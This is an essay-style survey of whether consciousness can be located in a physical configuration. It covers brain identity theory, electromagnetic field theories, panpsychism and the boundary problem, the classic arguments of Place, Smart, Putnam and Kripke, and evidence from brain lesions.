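# Whether consciousness can be located in a particular physical configuration: brain-based, field and non-local theories of mind

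## The question and the terms it needs

When a person looks at a ripe tomato and sees red, a pattern of activity occurs in their brain, much of it in the visual areas at the back of the head. Neuroscientists can record that activity, and hardly anyone doubts that it is related to the experience, but people disagree about how the two are related. If the experience simply is the activity, then it has a definite location, some centimetres inside the skull. If the activity causes the experience, or only accompanies it, the experience might belong to some other physical thing, such as the electromagnetic field that the neurons generate, or to something much larger than a brain. Philosophers have argued about this for centuries, and physicists and neuroscientists have since added their own theories, most of which contradict one another.

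"Consciousness" has several meanings, but this dispute concerns phenomenal consciousness. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like for a subject to be in it. *Locating Consciousness*, a paper in the philosophy of mind, gives the examples of tasting a mango and seeing a red rose. The mango itself presumably has no experiences. Phenomenal consciousness differs from being awake, since dreamers have experiences while asleep, and from thinking about oneself, since a person so absorbed in music that they forget themselves is still having an experience. A subject is whatever has an experience, and each subject has one point of view. For example, someone who sees and smells a tomato experiences its redness and smell together.

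In *Locating Consciousness*, the central difficulty is that nobody else can observe what an experience is like for the person having it. A surgeon who exposes the visual areas can see tissue and measure voltages, but cannot see the patient's experience of red. Researchers therefore look for the neural correlate of an experience, which is the smallest brain activity that suffices for it. It must be the smallest because the activity of the entire brain also suffices for seeing red, and that includes the activity of cells that keep the person breathing. The word "correlate" leaves open how the activity and the experience are connected.

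### Four relations between activity and experience

One possibility is that consciousness is identical to a physical configuration, in the way that lightning is an electrical discharge. The flash and the discharge are one thing under two descriptions, not two things that always occur together. The philosophical paper *Science and the Phenomenal* gives an example in which experiencing a salty taste is "the very same thing" as strong activation of the salt receptor on the tongue. The tongue is a poor candidate, since people can dream of tastes, but the example shows the form an identity claim takes.

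Production is a weaker relation. If brain activity produces experience as fire produces smoke, the experience is an effect over and above that activity, and the activity comes first, at least in the order of explanation. Production also reveals less about location. Knowing which neurons produce an experience locates its cause but not necessarily the experience itself, just as knowing where a fire is does not reveal where its smoke has gone.

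Two things can also go together when neither makes the other. A falling barometer and a coming storm are merely correlated, because low air pressure causes both. If the activity and the experience were correlated in this way, even a complete catalogue of neural correlates would list only which activity accompanies which experience.

The last relation is transmission, in which the brain lets through or shapes a consciousness that it does not make, as a coloured pane does with daylight. Brain injuries change or abolish experience, but this does not refute transmission, since painting over a window also darkens a room. The effect of brain damage on the mind is the best-attested fact about the two, and it fits all four relations about equally well. They differ in what else they allow. If identity holds, the experience can never occur without the activity, or the activity without the experience.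 Production requires every experience to have a producer, though something other than a brain might do the producing. Transmission at least permits awareness without brain activity, which is why its defenders take such an interest in reports from people close to death.

### Three families of theory

On a brain-based view, human consciousness is identical to brain activity or wholly produced by it. The identity theory is the stronger claim that each type of experience is a type of brain state. Many neuroscientists hold a looser view, for instance that a person becomes conscious of information when the brain broadcasts it widely among its systems, an arrangement known as a global workspace. Proponents of brain-based views disagree about which activity matters and where in the brain it occurs.

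Field theorists think the conscious thing is a physical field, usually the brain's electromagnetic field, and not the neurons that generate it. Closer To Truth's overview of these theories, *Electromagnetic Field*, describes several variants, including one that identifies consciousness with the field itself and another that focuses on spatial patterns within the field. Because the field is strongest in and near the tissue that generates it, field theorists put the mind in roughly the same place as brain theorists do, but the two disagree about which thing in that place has the experience. Critics reply that the field may only reflect whatever is really responsible for consciousness.

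The third family of theories treats mind as pervasive. Panpsychists believe that consciousness, in simple forms, is a basic and widespread feature of matter. According to *The Real Combination Problem*, their main motive is the apparent failure of attempts to explain consciousness in terms of physical matter as ordinarily understood. They reason that if no arrangement of mindless parts could produce experience, the parts may not be mindless. Panpsychists then have to explain how tiny subjects could combine into one larger subject, which is known as the combination problem. Cosmopsychists instead take the universe as a whole to be the basic conscious subject, from which individual minds derive.

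Choosing a family of theories is separate from choosing a relation between mind and the physical. Closer To Truth, for example, describes some field theories on which minds are identical to the field and others on which they derive from it. Transmission fits best with the view that mind is pervasive, but a panpsychist need not accept transmission.

### Three senses of "non-local"

Writers often call a theory non-local when it does not confine the mind to some region of the brain. The label covers three largely unrelated claims. One is that consciousness is spread across the brain, so that experience is not located at any single spot in it. The global workspace is non-local in this sense, and so is any field that spans the brain, but neither has to extend the mind beyond the head.

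Or the theorist may mean that consciousness depends on quantum entanglement, in which measurements on separated particles are correlated in ways that properties fixed locally in each particle could not explain. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), in *Don't forget the boundary problem!*, mention a proposal by Atai Barkai that entanglement is the basis of consciousness. Entangled particles can be far apart, but entanglement alone cannot be used to send messages, and the particles involved in consciousness could all lie inside one skull.

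The third claim is that mind extends beyond brains. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy cite the work of Itay Shani and Joachim Keppler, who propose that individual minds form within a quantum field that fills all of space. Evidence for one of these claims is often presented as if it supported another. A recording of widespread brain activity during an experience supports the brain-wide claim, but not the idea that minds reach outside bodies.

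### Where one mind ends

Knowing what kind of thing is conscious does not settle how many conscious things there are. Suppose that experience belongs to synchronised neurons. Synchronised neurons occur in a thumbnail-sized patch of cortex, in the cortex as a whole, and in the brains of two people dancing to the same tune. Which of these is a subject? The individuation of minds is what determines how many minds there are and what belongs to each, and the theories' differences over it are among their most instructive.

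The physicist Erwin Schrödinger posed the puzzle in a form that writers still quote. He observed that unities in nature nest inside one another: cells make up organs, organs make up a human body, and bodies make up a state. He asked why "unitary self-consciousness comes into the picture" at the level of the body, when the cell and the organ do not yet have it and the state no longer does. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy date the passage to 1951, but it comes from the first part of *My View of the World*, which Schrödinger wrote in 1925, as Latten (2025) notes in *Schrödinger's Doctrine of Identity*. The book was published in German in 1961.

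Schrödinger's answer was that there is only one mind, so there is nothing to individuate. "The plurality that we perceive is only an appearance", he wrote, taking the idea from Advaita Vedānta, a school of Indian philosophy in which the individual self and ultimate reality are one. Havel, in *Remarks on Schrödinger's Concept of Consciousness*, quotes him saying much the same in 1925, in 1944 and shortly before his death. This leaves much of the question unanswered, because even if there is only one mind, we still need to explain why it appears to be many, one to each body.

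Schrödinger explained the individuality of ordinary objects differently. In *Science and Humanism* (1952), he asked how a wrist-watch can be an individual thing when, according to quantum physics, its particles have no lasting identity. He answered that individuality comes from form or organisation, and that the material hardly matters. A man who returns to his childhood cottage after twenty years finds the place unchanged, though much of the matter in it, and in him, has been replaced. If a subject were likewise a certain organisation, and lasted as long as the organisation did, the question Schrödinger had asked in 1925 would return, because cells, organs and states are organised too.

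The philosopher Gregg Rosenberg made that difficulty precise, first in a 1998 chapter and then in his 2004 book, *A Place for Consciousness*. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy quote his question as "how consciousness can exist at the middle level of nature", between the particles and the universe. Things at the middle level do not have boundaries that everyone must recognise. A single cell can be described as an individual or as part of an organ, the reproductive system, an organism or an ecosystem, depending on what one wants to know. Experience seems different, because whether a pain is mine does not depend on anyone's interests. Rosenberg therefore wanted a boundary that exists in nature regardless of who is looking.

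Particles may have boundaries of their own, but they are far too small to have a human experience. Causal interaction is also a real feature of the world, and it connects parts into wholes, but everything interacts with something else, so the whole keeps growing. Rosenberg (2012), in *Causality and the Combination Problem*, describes the two outcomes as a world of only flickering micro-experiences and a world with only one cosmic mind. He argues that experiences could coherently merge by a rule similar to the one by which waves on a beach merge into a single wave. The harder problem, he argues, is finding a rule that starts merging experiences below the level of an animal brain and then stops.

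According to *Chapter 4*, a reader's summary of the 2004 book's argument by the online writer hypnagogue, Rosenberg objects that the idea of a complexity threshold for consciousness does not determine where the threshold lies. One can coherently imagine a world where it lies above the complexity of a human brain and below that of a national economy, so that the economy has experiences and its citizens have none. The example is meant to sound absurd, and it shows that "sufficiently complex" does not explain why the threshold lies where it does in our world.

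A participant in the same online discussion gave a more down-to-earth reply, that a subject extends as far as the parts of a brain can communicate through neurons, and that two brains wired together might become one subject. Most people with a brain-based view would probably say the same if pressed, and the claim has the advantage of being testable in principle. But Gómez-Emilsson and Percy's general objection still applies, because causal loops run past the brain, down to the nervous system of the gut, and out through the fingers to a keyboard and back through the eyes. Anyone who puts the boundary at the edge of the brain has to explain why only signals between neurons count.

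### Five boundary problems

Most researchers have worked on the binding problem, which is how separate activities in a brain, such as registering colour and registering shape, combine into one experience. The boundary problem is why a unified experience stops where it does, at the scale of a person rather than a cell or a society. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy argue that anyone who solves the binding problem must also answer the boundary problem, because a mechanism that joins experiences also needs something to stop it. They divide the boundary problem into five smaller problems.

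- The hard boundary problem is why experience has a sharp edge when most physical quantities fade gradually. A person hears the clock tick or does not, while the sound wave just gets weaker with distance.
- The lower-levels problem is whether there are subjects inside a person, and if not, why not. If synchronised activity across the cortex has a point of view, a synchronised patch of the same cortex might have one as well.
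- The higher-levels problem is the same question asked upwards. Members of a choir breathe and sing in time, yet the choir does not seem to hear the music as a further listener.
- The private boundary problem concerns neighbours of the same size. Two people can rest their heads together, close enough for their brains' electromagnetic fields to overlap, and neither feels the other's headache.
- The temporal boundary problem is how an experience holds together from one moment to the next although the activity underneath it keeps changing. Someone who hears a long note hears it as one note, and someone who wakes in the morning takes up yesterday's life.

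The five problems are separable, so solving one may not help with another. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy cite Rosenberg's assessment of the philosopher Michael Lockwood, who holds that physical interaction binds small experiences together. This could explain why each of us is not a swarm of little subjects, but people also interact with each other, so it does not explain why the binding stops at the person. A theorist can also place the mind's boundary at the edge of the brain by defining consciousness as what happens in a human brain-wide workspace, but must then either deny experience to every other kind of creature or have nothing to say about them.

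Some reject the hard boundary problem because the edges of experience may be fuzzy. It is hard, for example, to say exactly when you stopped noticing a background hum. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy reply that the problem arises even if experience has a sharp edge only some of the time, and that when we drift off to sleep, the contents of experience fade but its boundary stays put. They rely on introspection, so readers whose introspection differs have little reason to agree. They also reply to the suggestion that the sharp edge is an illusion, arguing that an illusion of unity would itself have to be a unified experience. That seems right about unity, but a unified thing can still have a vague edge, as a cloud does. The other four problems do not depend on the answer, since even a blurred boundary around one person's experience needs an explanation of why it lies around a person.

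Gómez-Emilsson and Percy propose a solution based on the topology of the electromagnetic field, but their five questions apply equally to theories that don't rely on fields, including identity theory and cosmopsychism. Answering them is often the quickest way to see what a theory commits its holder to.

Most findings bear on more than one theory. For example, patients whose main connection between the two halves of the brain has been surgically cut are a test case for brain-based views, field theories and panpsychism. The evidence is therefore easier to weigh by kind than theory by theory. The kinds also differ in what they can establish. An argument may show that a view contradicts itself, whereas a recording of brain activity can show only correlations.

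## Philosophical arguments for and against identifying experiences with brain states

In the 1950s, most philosophers who rejected a separate mental realm were behaviourists, who took talk about the mind to be talk about how people behave or tend to behave. For them, an itch was a temporary tendency to scratch. The British philosopher and psychologist Ullin Place accepted this account of knowing, believing and wanting, but thought it failed for pains, dreams and mental images, which seem to be events inside a person. In *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* (1956), he argued that accepting such inner events does not require accepting dualism, the view that experiences are non-physical and exist in addition to anything in the brain. The inner events might simply be brain processes.

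### The model of lightning

Place accepted the obvious objection that "I have a pain" does not mean "a certain process is going on in my brain". People described their aches before anyone knew what brains did, and it is not self-contradictory to say that a man is in pain while nothing is happening in his brain. But "is" can give a definition, as in "a square is an equilateral rectangle", or say what something consists of, as in "his table is an old packing case", which we find out by looking. Place meant "consciousness is a process in the brain" in the second sense, as a scientific hypothesis that could be true even though the two expressions differ in meaning.

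A cloud is a mass of water droplets in this sense, and anyone who walks into one can see the droplets. But nobody can find nerve impulses by inspecting a pain, however closely. Lightning is a better comparison, because looking at the flash doesn't reveal the moving electric charges either. Physicists had to establish by other means that the flash and the discharge are the same event.

Correlation alone does not show that two things are identical. The tides keep step with the moon, but they are not the moon. Place proposed that we count two sets of observations as observations of one event when the scientific account of the first immediately explains the second. Lightning passes this test as an electric discharge, because charges moving through the air give off the light that makes an onlooker report a flash. The moon also helps to explain the reading on a tide gauge, but only by way of the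 tide, which is a separate thing. The weak point of the test is the word "immediately". Someone who thinks that the brain produces experience as something separate will say that brain activity explains our reports only by way of the experience, just as the moon explains the gauge reading only by way of the tide. Place's test cannot rule this out without some further reason to think that brain activity explains the reports directly.

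Simplicity is one such reason, offered by the Australian philosopher J. J. C. Smart in *Sensations and Brain Processes* (1959). Smart meant that sensations are strictly identical to brain processes. A detective can correlate footprints with a burglar, but "You cannot correlate something with itself", so to say that experiences are correlated with brain processes is to treat them as something extra. Smart thought science was showing living things to be physical mechanisms throughout, and he found it unbelievable that sensations should be the only exception. If they were, special laws would have to tie them to the brain. The basic laws we know of relate simple things such as particles, while these would relate an experience to an arrangement of billions of neurons. Smart called experiences connected to the rest of nature by such laws "nomological danglers", a term he borrowed from the philosopher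 Herbert Feigl.

Experiments can show that the brain, not the heart or liver, is the organ involved in experience, but J. J. C. Smart thought they could not decide between the identity theory and epiphenomenalism, the view that the brain produces experiences that have no effects of their own. He compared epiphenomenalism to the Victorian naturalist Philip Gosse's theory that God made the world a few thousand years ago with the fossils already in the rocks. Gosse's theory fits all the evidence but leaves millions of facts unexplained.

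Critics still object that neuroscientists infer identity from correlation. Masi (2023), in *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory*, revives a version of the transmission view, the psychologist William James's comparison of the brain to a prism, which spreads light into colours without making it. The comparison does not refute Place and Smart, who had already granted that correlation is not enough, but it shows how much they rely on simplicity. Simplicity can decide only between theories that account for the facts equally well, and Smart conceded this by making his conclusion depend on there being no cogent argument for dualism. James's view also requires a consciousness outside the brain and some account of how the brain lets it through, so it is less simple and needs evidence of its own.

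### The orange after-image

Someone who looks at a bright lamp and then at a wall may see an orange patch, called an after-image. Nothing on the wall is orange, and a surgeon would find nothing orange in the person's brain. So, the objection goes, the after-image cannot be in the brain.

Place called the mistake here the "phenomenological fallacy", which is to suppose that someone describing an experience is describing objects on a kind of internal cinema screen, which must then have the colours described. He thought we learn to describe things in the world first and our experiences later, by reference to those things. So a person who reports a green after-image is saying that they are having the sort of experience they normally have when looking at a green patch of light. Smart made the same point by distinguishing the after-image from the experience of having it, and identifying only the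 experience with a brain process. The experience is not orange, just as the experience of seeing a tree is not green or leafy.

The reply deals with the colour of the image, but Smart knew of a harder version of the objection, which he credited to the philosopher Max Black. Even if the experience is a brain process, we still seem to pick it out by a feature, the way it looks from inside, that does not appear in any physiologist's description. This might leave us with dualism about the properties of experiences, even if not about experiences themselves.

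Smart answered that a report of an after-image does not mention any such feature. The speaker is in effect saying that something is going on which is like what goes on when they are awake, have their eyes open, and really see an orange in good light. Smart called the words "something is going on which is like" topic-neutral because they leave open whether the something is physical. In the same way, a person can truly say that someone is in the room without knowing that this someone is the doctor.

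This works only if we can notice that two experiences are alike without noticing in what respect. Smart was not sure that we can, and he said he was less confident about this reply than about any of the others. His doubt seems justified, because when a person judges that the after-image resembles the sight of an orange, the natural explanation is that both have the same look, and Black was asking about that look.

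### The causal argument

Many physicalists, who hold that everything about the mind is physical, now rely less on simplicity than on cause and effect. David Papineau's *Thinking about Consciousness* (2002) contains a well-known version of the argument:

1. Experiences have physical effects. For example, pain makes a cook pull her hand away from a hot pan.
2. Every physical effect that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. Nerve impulses and muscle chemistry are enough to move the hand.
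3. The effects of experiences do not regularly have two separate causes, each of which would have been enough.
4. Therefore experiences are physical.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject one of the first three steps. Epiphenomenalists reject the first. They must then say that the cook's pain plays no part in making her pull her hand away, or even in making her say that it hurts, so it is hard to see how anyone's talk about pain could express knowledge of it. On the identity theory, the pain is the brain process, so it has all the effects that the brain process has. Masi is therefore wrong to describe the theory as treating consciousness as an epiphenomenon.

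Dualists who think the mind acts on the body reject the second step. The evidence for this step is indirect. Physicists have found forces that act on all matter, and physiologists have not found an additional force in nerve cells, but nobody has followed every impulse in a living brain from start to finish. Good evidence that a mind had moved matter independently of the brain would undermine the argument. The third step is harder to deny. Two members of a firing squad may each fire a fatal shot, but it would be an extraordinary coincidence if every intentional movement had two sufficient causes.

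If the argument succeeds, it also closes the gap in Place's test, because it leaves no causal role for a separate experience between the brain activity and the report. But its conclusion is weaker than the identity theory, since it implies only that the pain is something physical. A theorist who identifies consciousness with the brain's electromagnetic field can accept every step, provided that the field moves muscles by acting on neurons. So can a Russellian monist, who thinks that physics describes what matter does and that experience is what matter is in itself. The argument also does not establish that one type of experience is always the same type of brain state.

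### Pain in an octopus

In 1967 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued against the claim that pain is a type of brain state. If it is, every creature in pain must be in that state. The identity theorist has to find one physical and chemical state that occurs in mammals, reptiles and octopuses whenever they are in pain, and never occurs in a creature that cannot feel pain. Any beings in pain on other planets would have to be in that state too. Putnam thought it very unlikely that such a state exists. The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans lived more than 500 million years ago and had at most a very simple nervous system, and most of an octopus's neurons are in its arms.

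Multiple realisability is the idea that the same mental state can occur in physically different systems. Putnam concluded that a mental state is defined by its role, not its material. On this view, called functionalism, pain is whatever state typically results from bodily damage and causes distress and attempts to get away. Functionalism therefore allows that an octopus and a human can both be in pain, just as a quartz watch and a sundial can both tell the time.

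David Lewis replied in 1969 that Putnam had overlooked that claims identifying pain with a brain state are implicitly about a particular population. "The winning lottery number is 3" and "the winning lottery number is 61" can both be true if they are about different lotteries. In the same way, pain could be one brain state in humans and another in octopuses. Jaegwon Kim later defended the idea by comparing pain to jade, which turned out to be two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Both are physical, but there is no single science of jade, and Kim thought the same might be true of pain.

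Species-relative identities preserve the theory, but they leave open what makes human pain and octopus pain both pain if they are different physical states. Lewis's answer was that they play the same role. That may be enough for beliefs and desires, but the identity theory was supposed to explain how pain feels, and it is not obvious that states with the same role must feel the same. It is also unclear why identities should be relative only to species. Human brains differ from each other, and a child who loses part of the cortex may recover an ability using another part, so the theorist may end up with identities that hold only for one person at one time. Those would be true but of little use for predicting who feels what.

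Others doubt that the different realisations exist. The philosophers Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro wrote in 2016 that multiple realisation requires that "relevantly the same function is performed in relevantly different ways" (quoted in Seth, 2025, *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*). Corkscrews that pull in different ways meet this standard, but a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design don't, because the difference in material has nothing to do with how they remove corks. For octopuses to meet it, researchers would have to show that they feel what we feel and that the mechanism responsible differs, not just that their brains look unlike ours.

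William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that philosophers often describe mental states and brain states at different levels of detail. Philosophers count human and octopus pain as the same despite many differences, then count the brain states as different because of details no larger than the ones they ignored. If both were described coarsely, the brain states might match as well as the pains do, while a finer description of both might leave neither matching. This weakens Putnam's argument considerably, but it does not show that he was wrong about octopuses. His example depends on what octopus pain is like, which nobody knows, if octopuses feel pain at all.

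### Whether the living material matters

Even if functionalists are right that consciousness depends on organisation, we can still ask how detailed that organisation has to be and whether anything that is not alive can have it. Block (2025), in *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?*, approaches this by distinguishing roles from realisers. A role is a pattern of causes and effects, and a realiser is the mechanism that carries it out. Fragility, for example, is a role that glass and cast iron share, since both break when struck, but its realiser is disordered molecular structure in glass and tiny cracks in cast iron. Many current theorists assume that consciousness belongs to the role. Block, who has criticised functionalism for decades, argues that it might belong to the realiser instead.

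One of his examples is the old puzzle of whether red things could look to one person the way green things look to another. In a 2026 interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, he described a possible real case, which the philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin first pointed out. We tell red from green mainly by using two types of cell in the retina, which have different pigments. One inherited form of colour-blindness puts the first pigment into both types of cell, and another puts the second pigment into both. A person who inherited both conditions would have the pigments swapped. Such people probably exist, and they would sort and name colours much as everyone else does. But given certain assumptions about how the cells connect to the rest of the visual system, red things would look green to them and green things red.

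If so, two people could have different experiences that play nearly the same role. But nobody knows how to test the assumptions about wiring, and a functionalist can reply that the swapped pigments change the visual system's organisation at a finer level.

Block draws comparative evidence from the evolution of nervous systems. Comb jellies probably belong to the branch that split off first from all other animals, and their nervous system works almost entirely by electrical signals. In the animals that researchers consider plausible candidates for consciousness, from insects to mammals, neurons also signal to each other by releasing chemicals. Block suggests that consciousness may require this electrochemical processing. Octopuses have it too, so if he is right, human and octopus pain share at least one physical property. The evidence is thin, because the candidate animals probably inherited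 chemical signalling from a common ancestor, which makes them closer to one case than to many independent ones. Chemical signalling may also have spread because it allows more flexible learning. Block told Carroll that he has no strong evidence for a biological requirement and considers it about as plausible as the alternative.

Block and Seth, who are often grouped together, disagree about what consciousness depends on. Seth defends biological naturalism, the view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. Block thinks that consciousness depends on the mechanism rather than the material. Neurons work by moving ions such as potassium and calcium across their membranes, and he would accept that a system using different ions could be conscious if it worked in the same way.

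Seth also discusses one of the best-known thought experiments against views like his, in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with silicon parts. Each part responds to every input exactly as the original neuron did, so the person behaves as before. It seems odd that any single replacement would end their consciousness, and just as odd that it would fade while they insist that nothing has changed. The thought experiment therefore seems to favour the view that consciousness depends on how the brain is organised rather than what it is made of.

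Seth first replies, following Block, that the story is circular, because if the material matters then experience would change during the replacement, and the person might not notice. He also replies that such a silicon part may be impossible. Neurons respond to nitric oxide, a gas that passes freely through cell membranes, so a replacement part would have to detect it at an enormous number of points. Some neurons also appear to fire partly to protect themselves from harmful by-products of their own metabolism. A part that did everything a neuron does might have to be more or less a neuron. Seth does not claim that this refutes functionalism, only that in brains it is hard, perhaps impossible, to separate what they do from what they are. A keynote speaker for the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology goes further, arguing in the abstract that roles and realisers are inextricable in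 living, conscious beings, so it is a mistake to ask which of the two determines consciousness (ESPP, 2026).

SelfAwarePatterns, in the blog post *Does consciousness require biology?*, objects that any realiser Block might name will itself play some lower-level role, so the dispute is about which level of organisation counts. This seems right as far as mechanisms go. A functionalist who requires organisation down to the chemistry of the synapse would disagree very little with an identity theorist who allows different ions. The two views are clearly opposed only if the material matters apart from anything it does. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) describe the extreme case, in which a perfect silicon duplicate of a person would lack consciousness simply because it is not carbon. They doubt that defenders of biology mean this, and suggest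 that these defenders more likely think carbon is a better material to build with. Carbon dioxide, for example, is a gas that can be breathed out, whereas silicon dioxide is a solid.

### Pain without its brain state

The arguments so far concern which physical state an experience might be. Saul Kripke argued in his 1970 lectures, later published as *Naming and Necessity*, that an experience cannot be a physical state at all.

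Place and Smart thought that experiences are brain processes but might not have been. Smart considered the objection that someone could imagine being turned to stone and still having aches. He replied that he could also imagine lightning not being an electrical discharge, and yet it is one. Kripke denied that identities can be accidental in this way. If the evening star is the morning star, there is only one object, and it could not exist without itself, although we might not know that it is one object. So if pain is C-fibre firing, philosophers' usual stand-in for whatever the real brain state is, then neither could occur without the other.

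It seems that a brain state could occur without the experience identified with it. We also seem able to imagine the motion of molecules without heat, even though heat is that motion. Kripke argued that we are really imagining a world in which the molecules move but nobody gets the sensation of heat from them, perhaps because the creatures there have different nerves. Heat still exists in that world, but we think it is missing because we normally detect it by the sensation.

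The same explanation fails for pain. Pain cannot go unfelt, so if we imagine C-fibres firing without the feeling of pain, we are imagining them firing without pain. Likewise, any sensation that feels exactly like pain is pain. The identity theorist therefore cannot say that we are confusing pain with a symptom of it, and has to find another explanation of why pain and C-fibre firing seem separable. If there is none, they are separable, and so they are not identical.

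The most common answer is an account of phenomenal concepts that Brian Loar developed in 1990 and others, including Papineau, have extended. A phenomenal concept is the concept of an experience that we get by having it, as in the thought "that feeling again". A neuroscientist can think about the same state through a concept learned from textbooks and recordings. Reasoning from either concept alone cannot lead to the other, so it will always seem possible for the experience to occur without the brain state, or the reverse, even if they are a single state. On this account, the illusion comes from how our minds store the two concepts, so the identity theorist can explain it without an imagined symptom.

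David Chalmers replied with a dilemma about whatever feature of human psychology is supposed to provide the explanation. The dilemma depends on whether we can conceive of a zombie, a creature physically identical to a human being but without experiences, that lacks this feature. If we can, the feature is as hard to explain in physical terms as consciousness. If we can't, the feature cannot explain our epistemic situation, because we have experiences to know about and zombies don't. Identity theorists usually answer that the feature is physical even though we can conceive otherwise, as their account predicts for every fact that involves experience.

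That answer is consistent, but it will not persuade anyone who doesn't already accept the identity. Neither side has shown that the other contradicts itself. They disagree about whether clearly conceiving of pain without a brain state is evidence that pain can exist without one, and philosophers have no independent way to check how reliable such conceiving is.

Seth generally distrusts such arguments because he thinks we learn little about our world from imagining situations, such as zombies, that the laws of nature probably rule out. This objection is stronger against the silicon neuron argument, which concerns what would happen if someone built them, than against Kripke's. Kripke did not need pain without its brain state to be possible under our laws, because a true identity holds under any laws and a single possible exception would refute it.

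### The explanatory gap

Joseph Levine drew a more modest conclusion from the same material in 1983. He compared "heat is the motion of molecules" with "pain is the firing of C-fibres". Once we know how molecular motion melts ice and boils water, nothing important about heat is left to explain. The second statement explains part of what pain does, such as how injury leads to withdrawal, but not why firing C-fibres should feel the way pain does, or like anything at all. Levine called this an explanatory gap, but he did not take it to show that pain is non-physical. Pain could be the firing of C-fibres even if we don't understand why, just as water is H₂O even if someone who drinks it knows no chemistry.

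The gap worried scientists before it had a name. Place quoted the physiologist Charles Sherrington, who could trace the causes from sunlight to electrical disturbances in the cortex but found the next step, seeing the sun, inexplicable. Place thought Sherrington was committing the phenomenological fallacy by looking for a bright disc in the brain. That may be part of the trouble, but the gap remains even without this mistake, because we can still ask why the brain process feels like anything.

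Some identity theorists deny that the identity of an experience with a brain state needs explaining. If Mark Twain is Samuel Clemens, we can ask what reason we have to believe it, but not what mechanism makes them the same man. On this view, the question of why C-fibre firing is pain has no answer, and we want one only because we mistakenly think of them as two things. Levine's supporters reply that once we know the historical facts about Twain, nobody feels that something is still unexplained, whereas with pain that feeling remains even when we know the facts about the brain.

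Block, a physicalist, accepts that the problem is hard and hopes that progress on smaller questions will lead to a breakthrough. He told Carroll about the psychologist Marisa Carrasco's finding that attending to something makes it look slightly bigger. Neurons in the early visual areas each cover a small region of space, and when a person attends to a point, the regions around it shift towards it. More neurons then cover that spot, which would make whatever is there look larger. This explains something about how things look, not just about behaviour, but it accounts only for the difference between two experiences and assumes that things look some way in the first place. Block also doubts that leaving physicalism helps, because dualists add a mystery without an explanation and panpsychists replace the explanatory gap with the combination problem.

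### What philosophers believe

Philosophers remain divided over whether the mind is physical. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of academic philosophers, 51.9 per cent accepted or leaned towards physicalism about the mind, 32.1 per cent accepted or leaned towards non-physicalism, and 15.9 per cent gave some other answer. On a separate question about theories of consciousness, about a third chose functionalism, around 22 per cent dualism, 13 per cent the identity theory and 8 per cent panpsychism.

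These are measures of opinion, and a majority of philosophers can be wrong. But they show that physicalism and the identity theory are different commitments in practice, since most physicalist philosophers do not identify types of experience with types of brain state. Putnam's octopus argument is a large part of the reason.

### What identity implies about location

If an experience is a brain process, it is wherever the process is. Sherrington remarked that nothing in the experience of seeing the sun suggests that it happens in the head. This is no objection, because someone describing the experience is describing the sun, which is far away. We do not now call an experience swift or circular, but Smart argued that if experiences are brain processes, we could agree to start, and the words would then apply to them literally.

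If a pain is a brain state, it might occupy several regions of the brain at once, just as a strike can take place at five factories. Functionalists can usually accept the same location for human experiences, because whatever plays the functional role in humans is in the brain or mostly in it. They differ from identity theorists over whether experiences could also occur in something other than a brain.

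The identity theory does not determine how many subjects a brain contains. It identifies types of experience with types of brain process, so if seeing red is process P, something sees red wherever P occurs. Suppose that P occurs in one part of a brain while the process that is smelling basil occurs in another. The two identities do not settle whether one subject has both experiences or two subjects have one each.

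The same problem arises harmlessly with lightning. A flash that looks single usually consists of several discharges down the same channel within a fraction of a second, and a forked flash may strike the ground in two places. Meteorologists can choose to count one flash or several without being wrong about what lightning is. This freedom seems to be missing with minds because, as Rosenberg argued, whether a pain is mine does not depend on how anyone chooses to count.

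An identity theorist can also claim that being a single subject is a physical relation, perhaps the rapid exchange of signals between neurons. The lightning model doesn't determine which relation to choose, and signals pass so freely between the brain and the rest of the nervous system that the brain's boundary is itself vague. Smart said it was "at present unknown" what distinguishes the brain processes that are experiences from those that are not. He guessed that a conscious process might be one in which the brain actively matches its input instead of merely receiving it. But many parts of a brain could be matching their inputs at the same moment, and his guess doesn't settle whether they make up one mind or many.

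## Experiments that alter or record brain activity

Smart left it to scientists to find out which brain processes are experiences. Their two main methods are to damage or stimulate part of a brain and observe how the person's experience changes, and to record brain activity during an experience and look for whatever accompanies it. Altering the brain usually gives stronger evidence, because a recording alone cannot show whether the experience would have changed without that activity.

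### Damage

About 69 billion of the roughly 86 billion neurons in an adult human brain are in the cerebellum, a structure under the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement. Very rarely, someone grows up without a cerebellum. In 2015 doctors in China described a 24-year-old woman who had come to hospital with dizziness and nausea. A scan showed fluid where her cerebellum should have been. She had not walked until she was seven, her speech was slightly slurred and she was unsteady on her feet, but she was plainly conscious and could tell the doctors about her symptoms.

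Consciousness therefore does not depend simply on the number of neurons. The case also counts against the idea that a subject includes every part of the brain that can communicate with the rest. The cerebellum exchanges signals with the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, through thick bundles of fibres. If that made it part of the subject, people without a cerebellum should lack some kind of experience, but nobody has identified one. The cerebellum might still have experiences of its own that nobody could report, so the evidence does not show whether a person contains smaller subjects.

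Much smaller injuries elsewhere can end consciousness. In 2016 David Fischer and colleagues studied 36 people with damage to the brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord. The damage reached one small area in the upper brainstem in ten of the 12 patients who were in a coma, but in only one of the 24 who were not. Strokes that damage the thalamus, a pair of structures near the centre of the brain that relay signals to the cortex, can have similar effects. In some people a single artery supplies the middle of both halves of the thalamus, and a clot in it can leave them in a coma or asleep for most of the day.

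Loss of consciousness after damage to the upper brainstem doesn't show that consciousness is located there, because the damage could stop other regions from working. Patients in a vegetative state open their eyes and have cycles of sleep and waking but show no sign of awareness. They can have a working brainstem and widespread damage to the cortex and thalamus, which suggests that the brainstem is not enough by itself for consciousness. The neuroscientist Björn Merker disagreed in 2007, citing children born with almost no cortex who smile, laugh and turn towards familiar people. Most researchers think the cortex is necessary for human experience, but they infer this mostly from the absence of behaviour that would indicate awareness.

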